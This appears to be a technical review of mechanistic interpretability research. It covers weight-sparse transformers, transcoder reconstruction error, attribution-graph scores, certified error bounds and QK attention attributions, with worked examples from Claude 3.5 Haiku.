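In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in a way that made their learned mechanisms easier to read. After each training step on Python code, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. To extract a circuit for a task, they removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss low, fixing each removed node at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss.

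The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In the circuit for closing nested lists, one head attends evenly to all earlier tokens, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token, which serves as a measure of nesting depth. Another head uses this average as its query and attends to the list only if the average is high enough.

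Both circuits contain steps that an attribution graph with frozen attention would leave out. The quotation mark detector acts through a key and the nesting depth acts through a query, so neither would get an edge for its effect on where its head attends. In the list circuit, where the head attends determines whether the output is one closing bracket or two.

Gao and colleagues used the list circuit to predict mistakes. The first head averages over the context, so a longer list should dilute the signal. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens, for example, give the same average as one in 20. As predicted, the complete model failed to close long nested lists correctly. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when a comment before it contained unmatched opening brackets. These tests are stronger than showing that the circuit performs the task by itself, because they confirmed predictions of new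 errors in the complete model.

Even here, the mechanism is not fully known, because the pruning keeps whichever nodes give a low task loss, and those nodes might solve the task in a way the complete model doesn't. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that this happens. Gao and colleagues themselves call their ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say full confidence would require stricter tests.

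### From small networks to large ones

The absolute-value and Boolean networks refute the idea that perfect reconstruction guarantees the right mechanism. They don't establish how often transcoders go wrong in language models, and the toy conditions made shortcuts easy. The Boolean CLT had twice as many features per layer as there were possible inputs, so it had room for a lookup table. No dictionary can do that for ordinary text, most of which doesn't appear in its training data. Lange and colleagues also report that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, and they can't explain why. The failure is unexpected because text that recurs word for word, such as licences, should be the easiest to look up, so one might expect shortcuts mainly there.

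Results from weight-sparse transformers partly transfer to dense models. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, which suggests they use a similar average, although they could find long lists hard for other reasons. In two preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues took an existing four-layer dense model and trained a sparse model to match its computations, along with maps between the two models' activations. When they switched the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. So some directions carry the same meaning in both models, but these experiments don't test whether the dense model computes them by the same steps.

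Sparse and dense models are less alike at the level of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares sparse models, including one from Gao and colleagues, with dense controls such as Pythia-70M. Many of the sparse models' nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models' weights. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, so developers cannot simply switch to them.

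## How much computation reconstruction error leaves unexplained

Nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, but researchers can measure the dictionary's reconstruction error. A dictionary can have a low error without recovering the true features. The transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested left 1 percent of the output unexplained, but its features matched the true neurons only loosely. The dictionaries behind published attribution graphs have errors of roughly 10 to 30 percent, so they miss part of the output, which the graphs include as error nodes.

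### The size of the error

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of several sizes and found that reconstruction error fell as the number of features grew. Their largest CLTs compare as follows.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

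The normalized error compares the size of the error with the size of the MLP outputs. If it uses squared lengths, as the training loss does, it understates how long the error is relative to the output. A typical error vector would then be about 34 percent as long as the true output in the 18-layer model and 47 percent as long in Haiku.

The effect of reconstruction error depends on what later layers do with it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by running the 18-layer model's replacement model without error terms. They sampled prompts at random and kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but gave it a probability below 80 percent. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of these prompts. The filter removes easy cases such as the end of a stock phrase, so agreement would probably be higher on unfiltered text.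 Replacement models built from per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of features agreed with the original less often.

Half is a poor result for a dictionary with an 11.5 percent error, and the reason is that errors compound. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, so it makes additional errors once earlier ones have changed its input. Suppose each layer adds an error of size $e$ and multiplies the error it inherits by $g$. After $n$ layers, the total is

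$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \cdots + g^{n-1}) .$$

The 18-layer model has 17 layers with an MLP, so $n = 17$ and the total is about $8e$ if $g = 0.9$, $17e$ if $g = 1$ and $41e$ if $g = 1.1$. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, and no network has a single $g$. But the formula shows that a modest change in how strongly layers amplify errors can change the total more than a modest change in the errors themselves.

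In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measured this amplification for SAEs by replacing the residual stream at a single layer of Llama-3-8B with its SAE reconstruction and running all later layers as usual. The original model's loss was 5.3 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

| Layer replaced | Same top token as the original | Loss in bits |
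|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 0.0% | 15.2 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 12.1 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 10.7 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 8.7 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 7.9 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 6.2 |

An early error has more layers to pass through, but this explains only part of its larger effect. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also compared the two runs shortly after the replaced layer, when every error had passed through the same number of layers. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers, while errors from layers 24 and later started smaller and hardly grew. In one of their examples, the premises are that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira, a violinist, is a musician. The model should continue "Mira is not completely" with "silent". It did so with the SAE at layer 24, but predicted an exclamation mark with the SAE at layer 12.

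The early-layer figures are so bad that they may partly reflect how the experimenters used the SAEs. They kept only the 64 largest feature values at each token, though not every SAE was trained that way. An SAE in the residual stream also replaces everything the model has computed so far, whereas a transcoder replaces only what an MLP adds. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference. The table is therefore good evidence that amplification can be severe, but not a guide to where transcoder errors do the most harm.

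### What an error node hides

The error terms in a local replacement model stop errors from compounding and restore the original output, but they don't explain where the missing part of each MLP output came from.

Suppose an MLP combines "capital" and "Denmark" into a direction for Copenhagen, and the transcoder has no feature for that step. The error node then contains the Copenhagen direction and has a strong edge to a "say Copenhagen" feature. The graph would correctly show that something at this layer and token promotes Copenhagen. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so a reader tracing the path back from the output would have to stop at the error node and would not see that "capital" and "Denmark" caused it.

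### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to summarize how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from graph influence, the summed strength of all paths to the output. In an unpruned graph, a random walk back from a logit always ends at a token embedding or an error node. The replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{Le},$$

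where $B_{Le}$ is the influence of embedding $e$ on logit $L$. When a graph has several logits, the calculation weights them by their probabilities.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let $u_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes from error nodes, and let $I_v$ be the node's influence on the logit, with $I_L = 1$ for the logit itself. Then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v I_v\,(1-u_v)}{\sum_v I_v} .$$

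A small graph shows the difference. It has one logit, two features $F_1$ and $F_2$, one token and two error nodes:

- The logit gets 0.4 of its input from $F_1$ and 0.6 from $F_2$.
- $F_2$ gets 0.5 from $F_1$ and 0.5 from an error node.
- $F_1$ gets 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from an error node.

The influence of $F_2$ is 0.6. The influence of $F_1$ is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, because it acts both directly and through $F_2$. The only way to reach the token is through $F_1$, so the replacement score is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. The remaining 0.44 comes from the error nodes, 0.30 through $F_2$ and 0.14 through $F_1$. The completeness score is

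$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6 + 0.7} = \frac{1.86}{2.3} \approx 0.81 .$$

The logit raises this average because it receives no direct input from error nodes, although nearly half of the influence on it ultimately comes from them.

That calculation averages over the logit and the features. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so a program that included them in the average would count them as fully explained and return $2.86/3.3 \approx 0.87$ for the same graph. Completeness scores from two programs are therefore comparable only if both average over the same nodes.

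### Why shorter paths score higher

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the two kinds of transcoder have quite different replacement scores but nearly the same completeness.

| Dictionary, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length can account for most of this gap. If every node gets a share $u$ of its input from error nodes and every path has $k$ steps, the completeness is about $1-u$ and the replacement score is $(1-u)^k$. On the earlier capital-city prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. With those lengths, the formula gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported scores. This is only a rough check, since the lengths come from a different prompt and real paths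 vary, but it suggests that the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do and scores higher mainly because its paths are shorter.

That isn't necessarily an improvement, since the unfaithful CLT in Lange and colleagues' Boolean network experiment also had shorter paths than the PLTs. Both dictionaries had zero error, so neither graph would have error nodes. Both would score 1 on both measures, even though one dictionary used the network's own steps and the other used a lookup table.

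Scores from different projects are also hard to compare. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained open CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B that explain only 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs. Part of the remaining error may come from storing the training activations as 8-bit numbers. Their library offers this compression to save disk space, and it introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent by itself. Yet they report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, well above the results for Anthropic's 18-layer model on the telephone prompt. The models and prompts differ, and some prompts are easier than others, so the higher scores don't show that the open CLTs are better. A graph score is weak evidence about a dictionary unless the prompts and method of calculation are also known.

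Draye and colleagues tried training a dictionary directly for a high replacement score, but they found training unstable and the results noisy, so they continue to minimize reconstruction error as a substitute.

### What pruning costs

People read pruned graphs, and pruning removes explained nodes along with error nodes. To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as error and recompute the scores. In the small graph above, removing $F_2$ would turn 0.6 of the logit's input into error. The replacement score would fall from 0.56 to $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, and the completeness score from 0.81 to $0.72/1.4 \approx 0.51$.

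They report the effect of different pruning thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The threshold is roughly the share of total influence that the retained nodes must account for.

| Threshold | Completeness | Nodes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

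The first cuts lower completeness only slightly. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node removed. The default setting leaves a graph that a person can read in one sitting, but 30 percent of the influence-weighted input to its nodes comes from error nodes or nodes that the reader can't see.

The diagrams in published case studies are even smaller, because researchers pick out the interesting nodes by hand and merge similar features into groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting nodes, such as features for "this is a math problem" on an addition prompt. This is a sensible way to present a finding, but the full graph's score doesn't apply to the diagram, which would usually score much lower.

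### Is the error noise?

If the reconstruction error were noise, it would be spread fairly evenly over inputs and contain nothing useful to a researcher. A graph with a replacement score of 0.6 would then show the whole mechanism, but somewhat imprecisely. If the error instead contains particular steps of the computation, the same graph could show one part of the mechanism clearly and omit the decisive part.

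The error is deterministic, since the MLP and the transcoder each compute a fixed function of the same activations. It is larger on some inputs than on others. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with mixed-up capitalization and some scrambled letters, and the model refused. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active at the start of the model's turn, but nobody can trace them back to the words that triggered them.

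This failure is unsurprising because the CLT saw little text of this kind in training. It makes attribution graphs less useful for studying attempts to get around a model's safety training, which often rely on strange text. The average error of 21.7 percent can't be used to estimate the error on such a prompt.

A stronger test is to put a known piece of information into the model and see where it appears in the graph. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) did this in Gemma-2-2B using MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by slightly adjusting the MLP weights in several layers. One edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The study built attribution graphs of the model before and after each edit, using the same CLT, trained on the unedited model, for both.

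Over 20 trials with one edit each, the replacement score on the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Rephrasing the prompt gave a similar result. Neither score changed much on prompts about other subjects that share the original fact, such as other landmarks in Paris, so the edit had damaged the CLT only for the edited fact.

Friedman and Song think that the error nodes absorbed what the CLT could no longer model, though they acknowledge inferring this from two aggregate scores. It must be true for the first edited layer, because nothing before that layer's MLP output has changed. The CLT's features therefore have the same activations as before and predict the same output, so the whole change in the MLP's output goes into the error node. In later layers, ordinary features can respond to this change. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, a feature in layer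 17 that promotes "Italy" became active at the end of the tower's name. A reader would see a reasonable chain of Italian and Roman features, but the step that connects the tower to Rome would begin in an error node.

The small graph also shows why the replacement score can fall so much further than completeness. Suppose the share of error in $F_1$'s input rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The replacement score drops from 0.56 to 0.21 because every path from the token runs through $F_1$. Completeness drops only from 0.81 to 0.66 because the other nodes' inputs haven't changed. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, completeness would drop even less, so it could stay high even when the graph is missing a step that everything else depends on.

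Friedman and Song also tried to repair the CLT by training it further on the edited model's activations, using general encyclopedic text. Training stopped early and the replacement score did not recover, probably because very little of this text involves the edited fact. Rare facts learned during ordinary training may pose the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues likewise attribute part of the error to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model represents.

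An edited model is a hard case because its new fact is certain to be missing from the dictionary's training data. The experiment proves that an error node can contain the decisive step, but it can't show how often this happens in unedited models.

### Worst-case bounds

A low average reconstruction error on ordinary text does not guarantee a low error on a particular prompt. Researchers have recently tried to replace these averages with guarantees, either for every input in some set or for text in general.

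Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the first approach. They started by testing how stable features are, comparing the 20 most active features before and after a language model rephrased a sentence. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across layers was 0.13 for GPT-2's SAEs and 0.54 for its transcoders, or about 5 and 14 shared features out of 20. For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs had the higher overlap, at 0.54 compared with 0.31 for transcoders.

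These changes are not necessarily the dictionaries' fault, since the model itself may process the two sentences differently. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the error directly. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of activations that contains those of the original sentence and of its rephrased versions, along with everything in between. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to its MLP on this set if

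$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H},$$

which means that no single coordinate of the output is ever wrong by more than $\delta$. For an SAE, $x$ itself takes the place of $\text{MLP}(x)$. A verification program pushes the whole set through both networks at once and finds a $\delta$ that is certain to hold. A search for bad inputs then gives an error that the dictionary is certain to reach. The true worst case lies between the two.

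For GPT-2, both numbers rise in later layers, so the rise isn't just a product of loose bounds. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the dictionaries become less faithful with depth, perhaps too unfaithful to interpret. But $\delta$ is an absolute quantity, and earlier work cited by Ameisen and colleagues found that the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth in GPT-2 and several other model families. An error that stayed at a constant percentage of the stream would grow with it. The rising bound is therefore weak evidence that dictionaries explain later layers less well. In Llama-3-8B, the later SAEs preserved the model's predictions much better than the early ones.

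More usefully, training can tighten the bound. When Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on its error over the whole set, the certified bound fell by about 90 percent and the average number of active features fell from about 73 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to survive rephrasing. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases, and a faithful dictionary should reflect that sensitivity. All these guarantees cover one layer at a time. Linking them into a guarantee for the whole model would require larger sets, about five times larger at layer 6.

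Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal take the second approach and ask what an SAE can guarantee about a model's average loss on new text. Write $R(M)$ for the model's expected loss and $R(S)$ for the loss after an SAE reconstruction, limited to features seen in a calibration sample, replaces the activations at one layer. Their certificate rests on the inequality

$$R(M) \le R(S) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

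Here $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the model with and without the SAE, $\eta$ is the probability that a new input needs a feature missing from the calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. Further terms allow for sampling error and shrink as the test sample grows. The certificate counts as informative if the bound is below 17.0 bits, the loss of a uniform guess.

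In Llama-3-8B, layers 20 to 30 pass with enough test data. Layers 4 to 16 fail with any amount of test data, because the bound never gets below 26.3 bits at layer 4 or 17.05 bits at layer 16. The failure at layer 16 is narrow and depends on the calibration sample. The first two terms add up to 16.2 bits, which would pass, and the missing features add the other 0.9 bits. More calibration text might remove most of those 0.9 bits. At layer 30, using eight times as much lowered $\eta$ from 25 to 0.3 percent, while the reconstruction gap stayed at 0.9 bits.

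The test is also easy to pass. When an SAE makes predictions worse, $R(S)$ is roughly $R(M) + \epsilon$, so the bound is roughly $R(M) + 2\epsilon$. With a model loss of 5.3 bits, an SAE could add almost 6 bits of loss and still pass. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though it adds 3.4 bits and preserves the model's top token only 36 percent of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal present the certificate as a test of whether the SAE preserves predictive information, not of whether its features are meaningful or causal. A pass at layer 20 is no reason to trust a circuit built from that SAE, though a failure at layer 4 is informative.

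### Wrong labels and other gaps without an error node

Error nodes mark where the dictionary reconstructs the model's activations inaccurately. A person can still describe a feature incorrectly when the reconstruction is accurate, and that mistake changes neither score.

Ameisen and colleagues found such mistakes when they studied addition. They normally label a feature by looking at text on which it is active, but for two-digit addition they could also run every problem and see exactly when each feature responds. They had first labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, because a 5 often followed in the examples, but it was the lookup-table feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, an earlier step in the calculation. They also had trouble telling apart features that represent approximate size at different scales. Some other features seemed to respond only to certain numbers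 because those numbers were common in the text.

The error would have misled readers into thinking that the model had the last digit of the sum one step earlier than it did. Nobody can list every relevant input for features related to refusal or to unknown people, and Ameisen and colleagues expect their labels for these features to be worse.

Labels can also be too broad. Researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became more specific as the CLT grew. Reducing reconstruction error by adding features can therefore make the labels less accurate, unless someone works out what the prompts that activate each narrow feature have in common. Grouping the features by hand makes the graph readable again but discards their differences. For example,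 one group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

The replacement and completeness scores also treat frozen attention as explained. When a head copies information from one token to another, the graph shows an ordinary edge, and no error node marks the missing explanation of why the head attended there. In a model with attention heads but no MLPs, there would be no transcoder error, so every graph would score 1 on both measures.

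## Case studies of attention: what frozen patterns hide

A graph can have high replacement and completeness scores and still omit the step that determines the answer, because neither score penalizes frozen attention. This omission matters most when the model's main task is to find the right earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which it makes their graphs essentially useless, and they describe two, both run on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

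### Copying "Sally" and choosing "B"

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. This shows that the model copied "Sally", but not why the heads copied from that token instead of "visiting" or "sad". The usual explanation is induction, in which the heads attend to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt" and the current token is also "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this mechanism in two-layer models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph could count as a step backwards.

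The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the prompt stops just before the letter of the answer. Haiku completes it with "B". In the graph, this answer traces back to a feature active on tokens following "(b)" and to the "B" token itself. A model that always picked the second option could have much the same edges, so the graph doesn't show whether Haiku used knowledge of history or a preference for the letter B.

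Ameisen and colleagues then investigated by hand and found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option. Interventions showed that these features are crucial. The researchers suspected that the features attract attention from the end of the prompt, but could not test this with graphs that freeze attention.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. They start from the attention score before the softmax, which is a product of the residual stream at the destination (the query side), the matrix $W_{QK}$ and the residual stream at the source (the key side). An SAE trained on the residual stream splits each of the two vectors into features, a bias and a reconstruction error:

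$$s_{qk} = \Big(\sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q\Big)^{\top} W_{QK}\, \Big(\sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k\Big).$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the feature activations at the two tokens and the $d$'s are decoder vectors. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of components. For two features, the term is

$$a_i\, a'_j\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j .$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. The terms add up exactly to the attention score, apart from any normalization step, which the researchers linearize. As with attribution graphs, this follows from the algebra and holds for any dictionary. If the SAE were poor, the terms would still add up to the score, but most of it would come from terms that contain a reconstruction error.

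With 100 active features on each side, plus the bias and the error, one head has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for a single pair of tokens, so a researcher sorts them by size and reads the largest.

Each term belongs to a pair of features, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Removing a feature on either the query side or the key side lowers the score by the sum of all the terms that include it. On each side, these sums add up to the whole score, so adding the two sides together counts every term twice.

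Keeping the pairs separate also shows how many comparisons a head makes. If the aunt in the earlier prompt is called Mary Sue and the text stops after the second "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. Suppose the matching pairs contribute 3 and 2 and the cross terms contribute 0. If the head compared the tokens along a single direction, each term would be the product of a query-side number and a key-side number. All of these numbers would have to be nonzero to produce 3 and 2, so the cross terms would be nonzero too. The head therefore makes at least two independent comparisons. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification. For example, the query-side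 bias also interacts with name features on the key side, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to names.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions explain one head's score for one pair of tokens, so a researcher first needs to know which heads matter. A transcoder graph doesn't show this, because each edge between two features sums over every route through the attention heads, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

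Kamath and colleagues avoid it by placing SAE features on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side, but never through a chain of heads. It has three parts, one through attention, one through the MLP and one through the residual connection. The attention part is

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t \left(d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s\right) \alpha^{h}_{ts},$$

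where $s$ is the source feature, $t$ is the target feature and $\alpha^h_{ts}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from the target's token to the source's. Each head's term is its head loading. The formula uses the target's decoder vector, where a transcoder edge uses the encoder vector, because Kamath and colleagues treat the SAE's encoder only as a tool for inferring activations.

The drawback is that edges through the MLP are no longer linear. They are gradients through the model's own neurons, so they may hold only for the prompt at hand, which is the problem that transcoders solve. Kamath and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this. One adds SAE features on the output of each attention layer to a transcoder graph. The other uses multitoken transcoders, described in an update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. A multitoken feature is computed at one token and carried to others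 by its own attention pattern, a fixed mixture of the original heads' patterns. In both cases, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They therefore accepted less general MLP edges to get smaller errors.

### Induction and opposites

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. One moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which activates a "last token was Aunt" feature there. Its attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side interacting with key-side features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The other group attends from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", and its scores combine a general preference for names with a preference for names of aunts and uncles.

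This is more specific than the textbook account, in which one head copies the previous token and another finds a match for the current token. But the difference may come partly from the method, since Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position on these heads.

To test the mechanism, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the input to those heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy the same information from "Sally" if they attended to it. In a graph with frozen attention, this intervention would have no effect. In Haiku, it stopped the model from repeating "Sally", and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of attention unusually well, but it doesn't isolate individual heads. The researchers had to steer roughly 3 to 10 percent of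 the heads, probably because other heads compensate.

A similar test worked for antonyms. Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' with "grand", the French for "big". The original graph had edges from "small" to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that "opposite heads" invert the meaning. The head loadings confirmed that a limited set of heads carries these edges. The QK attributions pointed to "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to predict "grand" and started to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

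This explains why the heads attend to "petit" on this prompt, but not how their OV circuits turn "small" into "large", or whether the same heads would turn "hot" into "cold".

### Marking the right answer

For the multiple-choice question, the attributions supported much of the earlier guess. A fairly small group of heads attends from the end of the prompt to option B, and their scores depend on "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of each score comes from these features interacting with the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. Context that calls for a multiple-choice answer strengthens this tendency.

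Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B. In two further experiments, they also added those features to option A or option C. They report that the model's answers confirmed the mechanism. These experiments rule out a fixed preference for the letter B, because the letters and their order stayed the same throughout.

Unlike the original graph, the new one explains why the model attended to option B, but it doesn't explain the factual recall that lets the model recognize 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace this step further.

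### Bananas and sums

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku for a yes-or-no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers expected the model to retrieve the color of a banana and compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this.

Tracing back from "Yes" leads to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and tracing back from "No" leads to a "discordant statements" feature. Both get strong inputs from features on the "banana" token, including banana features and generic noun features. These inputs differ slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite answers. From the feature-to-feature edges alone, "banana" would seem to cause "Yes" in one graph and "No" in the other.

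The head loadings show that one set of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, carries the edge on the yellow prompt, and a different set, the discordance heads, carries it on the red prompt. In both sets, color features on the query side interact with banana features on the key side. Yellow paired with banana raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and red paired with banana does the reverse. The stated color therefore determines which heads copy from "banana", and the OV circuits of those heads determine which feature the copied information activates.

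The weights support this account, and analyzing them requires no dictionary. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a query vector and a key vector that both equal $v$ have a score of $\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$. So positive eigenvalues raise the score of matching content, and negative ones lower it.

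The researchers added one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature on the query side of both sets of heads, but left the word "yellow" in the prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. This scaling result shows how later layers respond to a strong signal, but not that one head decides the answer in ordinary use.

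Turning "No" into "Yes" by steering the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" by steering the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it. This is plausible, but other differences between the two sets of heads, such as how strongly their outputs normally affect the logits, could also produce the asymmetry.

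The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when 6 replaces 5. The relevant query-side features represent numbers separated by intervals of 5, and they interact with key-side features for "5" or "6". The signs follow the same pattern as in the banana example. The evidence is attention patterns and attributions, and Kamath and colleagues report no intervention for this prompt.

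### Why one position wins

A QK attribution explains a position's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose each option in the multiple-choice question gets 8 points from a general preference for answer options, and option B gets another 2 from its "correct answer" features. The general preference ranks first among the contributions to option B's score. But the softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the 8 points shared by every option don't affect how attention is divided among them. The extra 2 points raise option B's share of the options' total attention from 33 to 79 percent.

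A researcher can find the terms that matter by subtracting the attributions at a rival position from those at the winning position. The researcher has to know which rival to use, though, and a long prompt may have hundreds of candidates. A negative term at a rival position can matter as much as a positive term at the winning one. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions at every position, so their results include these negative terms, but they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

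Rotary position encodings, which many models use, also complicate attribution. They rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so $W_{QK}$ is in effect a different matrix for each distance between two tokens. The expansion into pairs still works at any given distance, but the attention score now also depends on the distance, which is not a feature. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions several people with titles, where the model should probably attend to the most recent one. Their attributions don't yet explain how it would do so.

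Finally, sorting terms within one head works best if that head does a recognizable job, but often it doesn't. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 that failed for more than 90 percent of them. The paper attributes such failures to attention superposition, in which one head takes part in several unrelated operations and one operation spans several heads. A toy model that stores five operations in two heads has shown that this is possible. When operations share a head, a large QK attribution may belong to a different operation from the one being studied.

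### Dictionaries for attention layers

One response is to train an SAE on an attention layer's output. Because the output is a sum over heads and source tokens, a researcher can divide a feature's activation exactly among them. But several heads can contribute to one feature, each with its own QK circuit, and the SAE doesn't combine those circuits into one explanation.

He and colleagues instead replace the attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. Their low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each one reads a single direction from earlier tokens and writes a single direction. Its activation at token $i$ is

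$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j),$$

and its output is $z_i$ times a fixed vector. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32.

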